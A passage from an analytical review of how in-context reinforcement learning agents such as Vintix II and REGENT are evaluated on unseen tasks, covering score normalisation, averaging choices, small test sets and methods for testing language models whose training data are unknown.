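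Researchers could separate the two explanations for the successful domains by clearing the context at every step on the held-out tasks. The paper's curves over successive episodes cover only the training tasks, so they do not show which explanation is correct.

### New skills from a cold start

Both agents were tested on the same nine unseen tasks in Meta-World and Bi-DexHands, so their results are easy to compare. The table uses the scores of the original Vintix.

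| Skill | Vintix, cold start | Vintix II, cold start | Vintix II, demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bin-picking | 0.01 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Box-close | −0.04 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Door-lock | 0.35 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Door-unlock | 0.21 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Hand-insert | 0.19 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Door-close-outward (two hands) | −1.27 | −1.3 | −1.2 |
| Door-open-inward (two hands) | 0.29 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Door-open-outward (two hands) | 0.13 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
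| Kettle (two hands) | −0.99 | −1.0 | 0.0 |

From a cold start, the second agent did clearly better on only one skill, door-lock. Three times as much data, more than twice as many training tasks and a different training method made almost no difference to the other eight. The large gain in Meta-World came from the second agent's ability to use demonstrations.

The two agents have very similar scores on the two-handed skills. On door-close-outward, a score of −1.3 corresponds to a return of about 345, compared with 930 for random actions and 1,380 for the demonstrator. Vintix II's scores on this skill hardly varied between runs, and demonstrations barely changed them. Perhaps both agents repeated a trained behaviour that was wrong for this door, or perhaps they barely moved the door, if leaving it alone earns less than pushing it at random. Either way, the agents did not correct their behaviour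 in response to low rewards.

The four two-handed skills may have had too few related tasks in training. Only six training tasks used the same Vintix II input and output modules as these skills, while all 45 Meta-World training skills shared one set. The robot hands are also much harder to control, with 52 numbers per action instead of 4, so the number of related tasks may not be the main cause.

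Vintix II's scores on the Meta-World skills it had trained on help to explain its failures on new ones. From a cold start, it scored below 0.5 on 11 of the 45 trained skills, including 0.1 on picking up an object and placing it elsewhere. With demonstrations, it scored at least 1.0 on all 45. It could evidently perform these skills but often failed to identify which one the task required. A low score on a new skill from a cold start could have the same cause.

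The agent scored 0.0 on bin-picking, even after demonstrations. Recognising that the task involves picking and placing was not enough, and the agent could not work out the rest from its context. Its success at locking and unlocking a door and inserting an object is better evidence that it can imitate new behaviour, although the paper does not compare these scores with what the best skill learned in training would get on the same tasks.

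Training on other domains seems to have helped with this imitation. With demonstrations, a model trained only on Meta-World scored 0.46 on the five held-out skills, while the full agent, which saw the same amount of Meta-World data, scored 0.69. The transformer might have learned a general way of using demonstrations. But with only five test skills, success on one more could account for much of the difference.

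*Vintix II* acknowledges that the agent's ability to explore is still limited, since it does worse from a cold start than with demonstrations, and that its separate modules prevent it from handling an entirely new domain. The paper also lists too little data as a concern. The agent had about 0.8 transitions per parameter, whereas research on language models suggests about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that would take roughly 26 times as much data to reach. It is unclear whether more recordings of the same 209 tasks would help with new ones, because in the regression experiments more data on too few tasks made networks worse at new tasks.

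### Overlaps between training and test tasks

Some of the held-out tasks may be closer to the training tasks than their labels imply. In HumEnv, one task name appears in both sets and seems to refer to rotating the body around an axis. The agent scored 0.5 on the training version from a cold start but 0.1 on the test version, so the two may differ in a way the name does not show. For example, the rotations may be in opposite directions, and a minus sign may have been lost. Even if the tasks are identical, the overlap did not inflate the agent's test score.

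In MetaDrive, two of the four held-out maps have the same road label and number as a training map. One adds obstacles to a road that was clear in training, and the other removes obstacles from a road that had them. If the labels identify the roads, the agent had already driven on both roads in training. The other two held-out maps share a number with a training map but use a different type of road, so they are probably new layouts. The paper's text describes 16 training maps and 5 test maps, while its results cover 17 and 4.

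The overall pattern holds without the two repeated roads, since all 25 remaining new versions score at least 0.7 with demonstrations. But the repeats make MetaDrive's perfect average even less informative.

### Copying from the nearest demonstration

The results of Sridhar and colleagues suggest that an agent can do well on new tasks with very little learning. They began with a simple method, Retrieve and Play, which has no neural network policy and needs no training tasks. At each step, it finds the most similar state in the demonstrations and repeats the action recorded there. On unseen Meta-World skills and Atari games, the method beat the generalist agent JAT, even after JAT was trained further on the same demonstrations. On unseen ProcGen games, it beat the transformer of Raparthy and colleagues.

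Sridhar and colleagues made replaying a whole recording less likely to succeed. In the unseen games, the environment repeated the agent's previous action with a probability of 5% in Atari and 20% in ProcGen, so a fixed sequence of actions would soon stop matching the state of the game. Retrieve and Play can recover because it looks up the current state at every step.

REGENT adds a transformer to this method. The transformer receives the 19 most similar states from the demonstrations, along with their actions and, outside ProcGen, their rewards. The agent then combines the two policies:

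$$\pi_{\text{REGENT}}=e^{-10d}\,\pi_{\text{copy}}+\big(1-e^{-10d}\big)\,\pi_{\text{transformer}}$$

Here *d* is the distance to the nearest demonstrated state, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the current state exactly matches a demonstrated state, the agent copies the recorded action. The weight on copying falls to 37% at a distance of 0.1 and to 5% at 0.3.

REGENT consistently did better than Retrieve and Play, so the transformer contributed to its performance. But without the copying term, REGENT performed like a random agent in unseen environments. Training on 145 tasks had not produced a transformer that could handle new environments from demonstrations alone. Sridhar and colleagues think the copying term makes generalisation easier because the transformer only has to correct the retrieved action.

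Their theoretical guarantee, for tasks with discrete actions, also concerns copying. It limits how far REGENT can fall short of the demonstrator:

$$J(\pi^{*})-J(\pi_{\text{REGENT}})\;\le\;\min\big\{H,\;H^2(1-e^{-10\,d_{\max}})\big\}$$

*H* is the number of steps in an episode, and *d*<sub>max</sub> is the greatest distance from any state to the nearest demonstrated one. More demonstrations reduce this distance. But in a 100-step episode, the second term is smaller than *H* only if every possible state lies within about 0.001 of a demonstrated one. The formula does not include the transformer's skill, so the guarantee would also hold for an untrained network.

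REGENT's failures are consistent with this dependence on similar states. It struggled with two unseen Atari games that last about ten times as long as Pong, and with two MuJoCo robots whose bodies were absent from training. Sridhar and colleagues suggest that training on a wider range of bodies and improving retrieval from long demonstrations would help.

Vintix II's three successes on new Meta-World skills might also come from copying. The agent has no retrieval module, but a transformer could still learn to find the most similar state in its context and copy the action, especially as the demonstrations share the test's goal. The Vintix II paper does not report a score for Retrieve and Play on its version of the tasks. If that method also scored between 0.9 and 1.0, the agent's success would require only copying.

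The two agents also differ in which ML45 skills they can perform, which the average doesn't show. Polubarov and colleagues list REGENT's scores on the five held-out skills as ranging from 0.67 on bin-picking to 0.93 on box-close. Vintix II scored 0.0 on both of these. They do not state how many demonstrations REGENT had, so it may have had more than the 25 used in the direct comparison. Vintix II would find it harder to use more demonstrations, because its context holds only about 40 Meta-World episodes, whereas REGENT can search a larger collection and retrieve only the relevant parts.

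### Working with an unfamiliar partner

All the tasks so far involve one agent acting alone. A new partner is a different kind of change because the agent has to work out what someone else will do. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) tests this in a version of Overcooked, a game in which two players prepare and deliver meals together. The agent may have to work with an unseen partner or in an unseen kitchen. The partners include trained and hand-written policies.

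On the benchmark, Algorithm Distillation and the Decision-Pretrained Transformer, the methods behind Vintix and Vintix II, both often did worse than random actions with new partners and in new kitchens. Neither clearly improved over many episodes. The paper attributes the difficulty to having to infer a partner's strategy while seeing only part of the game. Nikulin and colleagues had similarly blamed a limited view for the Decision-Pretrained Transformer's failure in their grid worlds.

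The benchmark tested neither generalist agent, and a model trained on more varied tasks might do better. Scores below random also suggest a more basic problem than slow adaptation, since even a fixed policy that had learned to cook should sometimes deliver a meal. Comparing these scores with the agents' scores with familiar partners in familiar kitchens would show whether they had learned the game.

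## How do scoring and averaging change the conclusion?

In the published comparison on the five unseen Meta-World skills, Vintix II scores 8.2 percentage points higher than REGENT. Taking the plain mean of each agent's task scores instead puts REGENT ahead. The agents' behaviour is the same in both cases, so conclusions about which agent learns new tasks better can depend on how researchers turn returns into a single number.

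### What a normalised score measures

A normalised score puts random actions at 0 and the demonstrator at 1. Researchers need some common scale because they cannot sensibly average a raw score of 600 on a driving task with −100 on a heating task. But the gap in raw score between random actions and the demonstrator differs greatly from task to task.

In ControlGym's aircraft_1 task, random actions return −67,000 and the demonstrator returns −0.5. A controller that returns −670 would score

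$$\frac{-670-(-67{,}000)}{-0.5-(-67{,}000)}\;\approx\;0.99 ,$$

although its cost is 1,340 times the demonstrator's. *Vintix II* gives task scores to one decimal place, so the agent's 1.0 on this task is compatible with a return as low as about −3,350. If we measure progress by the logarithm of the cost, the controller that returned −670 has covered only 39% of the distance from random actions to the demonstrator.

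The ordinary scale is reasonable for checking whether the agent keeps the system under control, since a score of 0.99 rules out near-random behaviour, but it is a poor guide to running costs. It may also explain why matching the demonstrators looks so easy here. With demonstrations, the agent scored 1.0 on all three held-out systems, even though ControlGym's demonstrators use internal states of the system that the agent cannot observe.

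Other tasks have a much narrower scale. On the two-handed skill door-close-outward, the demonstrator's return is only 450 points above that of random actions, so a 45-point difference changes the normalised score as much as a 6,700-point difference does in aircraft_1. An agent can also outscore the demonstrator. For one SinerGym building in spring, the agent's normalised score was 1.2, a return of about −42 against the demonstrator's −90, so that demonstrator was clearly far from optimal.

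### What happens when the demonstrator improves

Suppose random actions earn 0 and an agent earns 360. Its normalised score is 0.9 if the demonstrator earns 400, but 0.6 if researchers train a better demonstrator that earns 600. In general, for a fixed return,

$$s_{\text{new}}=s_{\text{old}}\times\frac{D_{\text{old}}-R}{D_{\text{new}}-R},$$

where *s* is the score, *D* the demonstrator's return and *R* the random return.

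This complicates comparisons with REGENT, whose published scores use the older JAT demonstrators. REGENT's normalised score of 2.24 on taking an object apart shows that at least one of these demonstrators was weak. Vintix II retrains the demonstrators for that skill and six others, and notes that this lowers its normalised scores relative to REGENT's. Polubarov and colleagues made the same point about the first Vintix.

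The effect is probably smaller than the formula implies, because a better demonstrator also provides better training data and demonstrations, which should raise the agent's own return. All seven retrained demonstrators belong to training skills, so they cannot explain any difference on the five unseen skills.

### Three averages of five scores

*Vintix II* combines its scores with the interquartile mean, which Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues recommended for reinforcement learning in their 2021 paper, *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*. Researchers pool the runs from all tasks, discard the lowest-scoring and highest-scoring quarters, and average the rest.

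A few extreme tasks can dominate the mean. In one Atari comparison, two agents had normalised scores above 50 on a single game. Such outliers have little effect on the median, but an agent could score zero on almost half the tasks without changing it. Agarwal and colleagues found that the interquartile mean varies less than the median when there are only a few runs.

With demonstrations, Vintix II scored 0, 0, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0 on the five unseen skills. Treat each score as four equal runs, which gives 20 values. Discarding five from each end leaves three zeros, four values of 0.9 and three of 1.0, so the interquartile mean is

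$$\frac{3\times 0+4\times 0.9+3\times 1.0}{10}=0.66 .$$

The published figure is 0.69, presumably because it was calculated from unrounded scores. The table shows the same calculations for REGENT, which scored 0.31, 0.62, 0.65, 0.73 and 0.73 with 25 demonstrations.

| Summary | Vintix II | REGENT | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.58 | 0.61 | Vintix II either came close to the demonstrator or failed completely |
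| Interquartile mean | 0.66 | 0.67 | Five of Vintix II's eight zeros, and as many of its best runs |
| Median | 0.90 | 0.65 | How badly Vintix II did on the two skills it failed |
| Skills with at least 0.9 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | REGENT's partial success on all five |

Vintix II and REGENT have almost the same interquartile mean, but REGENT has a slightly higher mean and Vintix II has a much higher median. Vintix II's published lead of 8.2 points is exactly the difference between its interquartile mean of 0.69 and REGENT's plain mean of 0.608, so the paper seems to have compared two different kinds of average. With interquartile means for both, the lead would be two or three points.

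The same mismatch seems to affect the 45 training skills, where the paper reports 85% for Vintix II from a cold start and 82% for REGENT with 100 demonstrations. The published task scores give these results:

| Average over 45 training skills | Vintix II, cold start | REGENT, 100 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| Interquartile mean | 0.85 | 0.87 |

REGENT scores higher on both averages. Coming within two points of it without any demonstrations would still be a good result for Vintix II, but the gap between their means is larger because Vintix II failed to identify some skills from a cold start.

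The interquartile mean is also less suitable for five tasks than for the 26 or 55 Atari games on which Agarwal and colleagues used it. It discards the lowest and highest quarters of the values, and with five tasks and equal numbers of runs, each task supplies only a fifth of them. An agent would therefore score 1.0 if it mastered four skills and failed completely at the fifth, and 0 if it mastered one skill and failed at the other four, even though that one success might be the most interesting result of the experiment.

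The published average also hides a failure in ControlGym. From a cold start, Vintix II scored 1.0, 1.0 and −4.5 on the three held-out systems, and the last score is far worse than random actions would get. The published average is 0.99, but the plain mean is −0.83. Even the interquartile mean would be only about 0.08 if each system supplied four runs with equal scores, so the failed system probably contributed fewer values than the others.

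The performance profile, which plots the share of runs that exceed each possible score, is a better summary for large test sets. For Vintix II on the five skills, it would stay flat at 60% from just above 0 to nearly 0.9, which makes the split between success and failure obvious. With only five tasks, though, researchers can report all five scores.

### What five test tasks can establish

One well-measured success shows that an agent can handle at least one new task, provided the researchers have ruled out recall of a training task and a fixed policy that happened to work. Estimating how often the agent would succeed on new tasks requires testing it on many more.

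Vintix II succeeded on three of five skills. If these were a random sample of all the skills we care about, the exact 95% confidence interval for its success rate would run from about 15% to 95%. Even if it had succeeded on all five, the lower limit would be 48%. Researchers would need roughly 90 tasks to estimate a rate near 60% to within ten percentage points.

Rankings are just as uncertain. Vintix II beat REGENT on three of the skills and lost on two. Even if it had won all five, the evidence would have been fairly weak, because one of two equally good agents would win all five one time in sixteen. The true uncertainty is larger still, because the five skills are not a random sample.

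Error bars in published results usually don't show how much a score would change on different tasks. The stratified bootstrap, which Agarwal and colleagues recommend, repeatedly resamples the runs within each task and recalculates the average, but keeps the same tasks throughout. The resulting interval therefore estimates only how much the score would vary if someone repeated the experiment on those tasks.

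With demonstrations, Vintix II's scores varied far more between skills than between runs. The reported spread between runs was at most 0.01 on each of the five skills, while the standard deviation between skills was 0.53. If the skills are a sample from a larger set, the standard error of the mean is about 0.24, and more runs on the same five skills would barely reduce it.

Researchers can repeat a run by testing one trained network again or by training the network again from scratch. Sridhar and colleagues trained REGENT three times, and its bin-picking score had a standard deviation of 0.14 across the three. *Vintix II* reports four random seeds for its tests but does not describe training the full network more than once. Its small error bars may therefore be a poor guide to what a second training run would produce. Training such a large network several times is expensive, so a single training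 run is understandable, but it makes small differences from other agents even weaker evidence that one agent is better.

### Choices made before anyone calculates a score

Polubarov and colleagues compared results for the first Vintix at the number of episodes that worked best for each task. A fixed cut-off could penalise an agent that was still improving, because some tasks take longer to learn than others. But someone using the agent on a new task doesn't know the best stopping point in advance, and choosing the highest of several noisy scores inflates the result. If an agent's true score stays at 0.80 and each measurement has a standard deviation of 0.05, the best of ten independent measurements will average about 0.88. Polubarov and colleagues averaged over 100 episodes after the chosen point, which should greatly reduce the inflation. Researchers could avoid the inflation by choosing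 the number of episodes in one set of runs and measuring the score in another.

Reporting maximum instead of final performance can reverse a ranking. On an Atari benchmark, CURL had appeared better than an older method, DER, partly because CURL's developers reported maximum performance while others reported final performance. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER the same way, it did far better than CURL's published results. Their repeated runs strongly suggested that DER was the better method.

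Scores also depend on the number of demonstrations. REGENT's mean on the five unseen skills rose from 0.61 with 25 demonstrations to 0.73 with 50, 0.79 with 75 and 0.83 with 100. The comparison with Vintix II gave both agents 25 demonstrations, or 2,500 steps. Using the same number shows which agent makes better use of the same information, but it hides REGENT's advantage of not having to fit every demonstration into its context. A plot of each agent's score against the number of demonstrations would show both. The first Vintix received 5,000 steps of demonstrations, twice as many as Vintix II, so extra demonstrations cannot explain Vintix II's gains over it.

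Researchers often copy a rival method's scores from an earlier paper to save computing time and avoid the risk of running the method badly. Sridhar and colleagues compared REGENT with the best published scores for the transformer of Raparthy and colleagues, because the transformer's weights were not public and training it would have needed more memory than they had. With four demonstrations each, REGENT scored 12.33 points in the game Plunder and the transformer scored 2.5. But the earlier tests had stopped after 200 steps, before the games' normal end, and Sridhar and colleagues think this probably explains why the transformer was close to random in some games. Part of REGENT's lead may therefore come from having longer to play. Copied scores also reflect the averaging and demonstrators used in the earlier paper, as in the comparison with Vintix II.

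The choice of test tasks can favour an agent. Vintix II chose its three ControlGym test systems partly because the demonstrator performed reliably on them. It dropped five other systems from the benchmark because no controller it tried was stable, and it left out some SinerGym tasks that were too noisy. Such exclusions are hard to avoid, since an unreliable demonstrator gives poor training labels and a meaningless reference score. But they limit the result to problems that an existing controller can already solve. An agent that learns from its own rewards would be most useful on the other problems, where raw returns could replace the normalised score.

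Tuning on the test tasks is a subtler problem. Sridhar and colleagues compared context sizes, orderings and distance measures on the same unseen environments that they used for the main results. Their final settings, including a context of 20 states, did best overall. Such comparisons have to use unseen tasks, because settings that help on familiar tasks may not help on new ones. The paper does not say whether the results influenced the choice of settings, but if they did, the test tasks were no longer fully held out. The researchers took another setting, the rate at which REGENT stops copying, from earlier work and used the same value everywhere. A separate group of tasks for choosing settings would solve the problem, as it would when choosing between saved versions of a network. In Meta-World, this would mean removing a few of the 45 skills from training.

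Researchers also have to decide how to score a task that the network cannot attempt, such as the hand-over skill in Bi-DexHands. *Vintix II* gives it a score of 0, the level of random actions, and calls this conservative. Including the task is better than dropping it without saying so, which would make the agent look more general than it is. But the zero is assigned, not measured, and here it raises the agent's average, so it isn't conservative. From a cold start, the agent's mean on the other four skills was −0.48, and adding the zero raises it to −0.38. The interquartile mean would rise from −0.45 to −0.27. The published average of −0.43 is closer to −0.45, so it may not include the task. It would be clearer to report that the agent could attempt four of the five skills and then give its scores on those four.

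### What to report for each task

Most of these problems disappear if readers can recalculate the averages themselves. For every held-out task, they would need:

- the raw returns of the agent, random actions, the demonstrator and the best fixed policy, along with the success rate where the task has one;
- the agent's score in its first episode and after a number of episodes fixed in advance;
- its score at each demonstration budget, next to the score of a method that copies the nearest demonstrated action;
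- the spread between tests of one trained network and, separately, between networks trained from scratch;
- whether the network could attempt the task, and whether anyone used the task to choose a setting.

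## Can language models be tested this way when their training data are unknown?

Vintix II's developers can list the 209 tasks they trained it on, but nobody outside a language model's developer can list that model's training tasks. The training text covers much of the public web, and developers usually train the model further on tasks they don't disclose. A task that looks new may therefore have been in training, and without the list, researchers cannot calculate how well the best of the trained behaviours would do on it.

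Theory suggests that the missing list of training tasks matters a great deal. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, treat the training text as a mixture of hidden tasks and prove that, under mild assumptions, a frozen model can efficiently pick up one of them from examples in its prompt. They conclude that in-context learning is more about identifying a task than learning it. Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025), in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, argue that a model's in-context performance on any task depends mathematically on the collection of tasks it saw in training.

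Researchers replace the held-out split with recent tasks, with familiar tasks whose labels, numbers or rules they have changed, or with new games that they keep private.

### Tasks published after the training cutoff

The simplest substitute is to test the model on a task that nobody had published when the developer collected the training text. Li and Flanigan (*Task Contamination*, 2023) compared how several models, including the GPT-3 series, performed on datasets from before and after their training cutoffs. The models did better on the older datasets, even after the researchers allowed for differences in difficulty. On classification tasks too recent to have been in the training data, the models rarely did significantly better than they would have by always giving the most common answer.

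Task contamination means that the training data contained examples of the task, though not necessarily the test questions. A model can then have learned the task during training, and the examples in the prompt only have to trigger what it learned.

Examples can also help a model recall the test data. Golchin, Surdeanu and colleagues (2024), in *Memorization in In-Context Learning*, found that prompts with examples usually brought out more memorised training data than prompts without them. Where examples improved performance, the improvement correlated very strongly with this memorisation. The correlation does not prove that memorisation caused the gains, since widely copied datasets may also be easier. Even so, it makes better performance with a filled prompt than with an empty one weaker evidence against recall in a language model than in a control agent, where it is good evidence.

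A drop after the cutoff has other possible causes too, because newer datasets are often harder. Comparing two models with different cutoffs helps to separate the causes. Let *B* be the tasks published between the two cutoffs and *A* those published after both. The newer model's extra advantage on *B* is

$$E=\big[s_{\text{new}}(B)-s_{\text{old}}(B)\big]-\big[s_{\text{new}}(A)-s_{\text{old}}(A)\big],$$

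where *s* is a model's score. Suppose the newer model leads by 70% to 50% on *B* and by 62% to 48% on *A*. It is 14 points better on tasks that neither model could have seen, so only the other 6 points on *B* suggest contamination. Even these might have another cause if the newer model's general advantage happens to be larger on the kind of task in *B*.

The test can also miss contamination when a new dataset uses an old task, such as judging whether film reviews from 2026 are positive. In control, this would be like testing an agent on new random draws from its training distribution.

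Open problems are the extreme case, because no training text can contain a solution that nobody has found. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that Levent Alpöge and the model Claude produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. A model could not have recalled such a proof from its training data, but it could have combined methods it learned in training, so the result would be weak evidence about what the model learns from its context.

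### Changing the labels

Another approach keeps the task's inputs and changes the answers, or labels, in the prompt. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min et al., 2022) found that random labels barely reduced accuracy on many classification and multiple-choice tasks. Pan and colleagues later used random and abstract labels to separate task recognition from task learning. The table shows how each change should affect a model that relies only on task recognition or only on task learning.

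| Labels in the prompt | Pure recognition | Pure learning from the examples |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Accuracy stays about the same | Accuracy falls to chance |
| Flipped, so that "positive" means negative | Keeps the usual meanings | Follows the flipped meanings |
| Abstract, such as arbitrary symbols | Stays near chance | Improves with more examples |

A model that is accurate with random labels may still be able to learn from labels. It may infer that the labels are unreliable and rely on what it learned in training instead. Golchin and colleagues' results suggest another explanation for high accuracy with random labels, since examples without their labels were the most effective part of the prompt at bringing out memorised data.

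Following flipped labels does not prove learning either, because the model may already have stored "the opposite of the usual answer" as a rule. Suppose it starts with odds of 99 to 1 in favour of the usual meanings and assigns each label a 5% chance of being wrong. Each flipped example is then 19 times as likely under the opposite rule as under the usual one. After two flipped examples, the odds are 361 to 99 in favour of the opposite rule, so a model that only chooses between two stored rules will already have switched.

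Abstract labels are a better test if the rule behind them is also unfamiliar. In an example from *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers* (2025), ChatGPT had to work out how words map to numbers. Given only that "cat" goes with 10 and "fish" with 25, it replied that many rules would fit. After two more pairs, "deer" with 17 and "dog" with 13, it found the rule, which multiplies the word's length by the alphabet position of its first letter and adds one. For example, "bird" gives 4 × 2 + 1 = 9. This exact rule is unlikely to have appeared in the training data, although all its parts were familiar. This is only one example, and ChatGPT might answer differently on another attempt.

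It also helps to check what a prompt contributes when its examples contain no useful evidence. As a control for sentiment classification, *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) replaces the example sentences with neutral statements of fact but keeps the format and the possible answers. Any benefit that remains must come from something other than the sentiment of the examples.

### A large test with artificial tasks

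*Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (de Wynter, 2025) tested models on strings of digits, letters and arbitrary symbols, generated from formal rules to avoid familiar language. Eight of the nine tasks had yes-or-no answers. In one task, the model decided whether a binary string contained an even number of zeros. In others, it checked a path through a maze or the final balance of a vending machine. The prompts held up to 100 examples, and four models from 2023 and 2024 made 1.89 million predictions each. De Wynter deliberately mislabelled 5% of the data, so a model that had learned the rule should score about 95%.

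For five tasks, the study also trained conventional classifiers, such as decision trees. The table gives accuracies in per cent. The averages use the best prompt for each task. For reversal and stack operations, they leave out models whose context window was too small for the prompt.

| Task | Average of the models | Best model | Best conventional classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even number of zeros | 80 | 90 | 95 |
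| Finding a fixed pattern | 94 | 96 | 87 |
| Checking a reversed string | 61 | 77 | 72 |
| Checking stack operations | 73 | 92 | 72 |
| Checking a vending machine's balance | 81 | 94 | 84 |

The comparison favours the classifiers, which had 2,000 training examples, while a prompt held at most 100. Still, the models' uneven results are surprising if they were running a general learning algorithm. They almost solved the pattern task but did much worse at checking a reversed string. When they had to calculate the vending machine's balance instead of checking it, none got more than 20% right, and extra examples hardly helped.

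On most tasks, accuracy rose with the number of examples and was highest at 50 to 100. Part of this rise came from the models learning how to answer. In one maze task, when prompts had examples but no instructions, average accuracy was 9% with two examples and 77% with 100. Guessing would get about half the answers right, so with two examples the models must have been giving mostly invalid answers, which de Wynter counted as errors.

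Replacing the instructions with random words had little effect once the prompt contained enough examples, so the models could evidently infer what to do from the examples alone. But checking for an even number of zeros is a standard problem in computer science, so the models may have recognised some of these tasks.

De Wynter also gave GPT-4o only examples with negative labels, and its average accuracy was higher than with any other choice of examples. It may simply have given fewer invalid answers, since its averages in the main experiments were only between 43% and 58%, depending on the prompt, and always answering "no" would score about 50%. The result is therefore weak evidence that GPT-4o did not need to compare positive and negative cases.

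The main evidence against robust learning came from test strings that followed the same rule as the examples but came from a different distribution. Accuracy fell as the difference between the distributions grew, and the decline was about three times as steep when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning as with most other prompts. De Wynter concludes that in-context learning meets the mathematical definition of learning but is not robust, because the models rely on statistical regularities in the prompt.

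This conclusion may not hold for current models, because the study excluded models trained to reason at length before answering. De Wynter expects those models to do better, though still unevenly across similar tasks.

### Changing the numbers or the rules

Researchers can also turn a familiar question into a template and fill it with new numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues (2024) did this with school mathematics problems in *GSM-Symbolic*. Models did worse when only the numbers changed, and adding an irrelevant clause reduced some models' accuracy by up to 65%.

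One criticism is that small drops can arise by chance. If a model has a 90% chance of solving each of 100 questions, the standard deviation of its score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9\times 0.1}{100}}=0.03,$$

or 3 percentage points. Across 50 versions of the test, its best and worst scores would typically differ by about 13 points, even if it never relied on memorised answers. New numbers can also make the arithmetic harder.

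Changing the numbers in a problem is the language-model equivalent of a parametric variation, and success is limited as evidence of learning in the same way. The test can show that a model memorised the answer, but not that it applied a stored method.

Changing the rule is a more demanding test. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu et al., 2023) tested models on unusual versions of familiar tasks, such as addition in base nine, where 15 + 26 is 42 rather than the 41 of base ten. Models generally did worse on the unusual versions, but often better than chance, so they were not just repeating the familiar procedure. Again, a drop in performance is hard to interpret, because people also find base nine harder than base ten.

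The puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 take this further, since each has its own rule. The model sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Current models pass both tests. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2.

However, puzzles can still resemble the training data even if each one has a new rule. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's report on its latest benchmark, explains how a developer could generate millions of similar puzzles, have a model solve them, check the answers automatically and train on the successful reasoning. If the generated puzzles cover the possible rules densely enough, the model hardly needs to adapt during the test.

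The foundation believes that something like this has happened, whether by accident or design. It cites the reasoning of Gemini 3 Deep Think, which received the grids as numbers. The prompt did not name the benchmark or explain which number stood for which colour, yet the model's reasoning used the benchmark's colours, green for 3 and magenta for 6. This strongly suggests that the training data contained many ARC puzzles, but we can't infer from it how much of the model's score depended on them.

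### Learning from rewards in the prompt

In all these tests, the prompt contains worked examples or states the rule. A model that learns by reinforcement has to try an answer and find out whether it was right. *LLMs Are In-Context Reinforcement Learners* (2024) tested this with two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-3.5-mini, on five classification tasks. One task was to sort bank customers' questions into 77 categories. After each answer, the prompt grew to include the question, the model's answer and a message saying whether the answer was right.

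In most cases, this simple version left the models less accurate than they had been with an empty prompt. They kept choosing the same few categories, so they rarely discovered the right answers for the others.

The researchers then built a fresh prompt for each new question from a random tenth of the past attempts, which made the model's answers more varied. They also left out every wrong answer, because the models had trouble learning from negative feedback. The table shows how much the revised method raised accuracy above its level with an empty prompt.

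| Task | Categories | Gain for Llama (points) | Gain for Phi (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking-77 | 77 | 48.8 | 46.2 |
| Clinic-150 | 150 | 56.8 | 55.2 |
| NLU | 68 | 36.8 | 33.4 |
| TREC | 6 | 36.0 | 9.0 |
| TREC-fine | 50 | 50.2 | 22.4 |

On the banking task, Llama's accuracy rose from 17.2% to 66.0%. The models clearly benefited from their own experience, but the procedure around them supplied the randomness needed for exploration and used the rewards to select correct answers. This left a set of correct examples in the prompt, much as in ordinary in-context learning.

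The categories also had meaningful names, and the datasets were public. At the start, Llama got about one answer in six right, so it soon had correct examples to build on. With meaningless labels, only about one guess in 77 would have been right at first. Repeating the experiment with meaningless labels would show how much the results depended on what the models had already learned in training.

Further training can teach a model to use longer histories of rewards. Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *RL + Transformer = A General-Purpose Problem Solver*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on recorded play from 250 maps of Frozen Lake, a game where an agent must reach a goal without falling through holes it cannot see. They shuffled the episodes, so the data contained no steady improvement for the model to imitate. With its weights frozen, the model's success rate on 50 unseen maps of similar size rose from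 10% to 90% within about 30 episodes. The model improved less on larger maps.

The shape of this curve is misleading. The model explored badly by itself, so the researchers began each test with random moves and gradually handed over control during the first 20 episodes. The initial 10% reflects random play, and even a model that already knew the map would have appeared to improve. The final 90% is better evidence, because the map was hidden and its holes were in new places. In most of the remaining failures, the model kept walking the same loop instead of exploring the rest of the map.

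In another experiment, the context contained two paths that crossed, and the model had to switch from one to the other to reach the goal. It did so on all ten maps. This required more than repeating a successful episode, but every test was a version of the game it had trained on.

*Training a Generally Curious Agent* (Tajwar et al., 2025) tests transfer between different kinds of task. Its method, PAPRIKA, trains a language model on groups of text-based tasks that require gathering information, such as Twenty Questions and Mastermind. The model could still improve on a group that was left out of this training. Later training of Qwen3-14B on several games also improved its performance on unseen games.

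These splits apply only to the extra training. If the models already knew the rules of games such as Mastermind, that training may only have taught them to explore more carefully, rather than to work out an unfamiliar game.

### New games with private test sets

ARC-AGI-3 was designed to test agents on games that they could not have read about. Each game is a 64 × 64 grid in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the agent can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell. It is not told what the actions do or how to win, and the standard prompt contains little more than "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." The first level is easy, and later levels require the agent to combine what it has learned.

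The foundation built 25 public games, 55 semi-private games for testing models through their developers' servers, and 55 fully private ones for a competition. The private games are harder than the public ones and use mostly different mechanics. To check that two games differed, the designers asked whether one program that solved both could be at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. If so, the games were probably too similar. This check compares the games only with one another, so it cannot measure how much they differ from a model's training data.

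Ten members of the public tried each game, and at least two had to finish it on their first attempt. The score compares an agent's number of actions with a baseline from the people who completed the level. For level *l*,

$$S_l=\min\left(1.15,\;\frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)^2,$$

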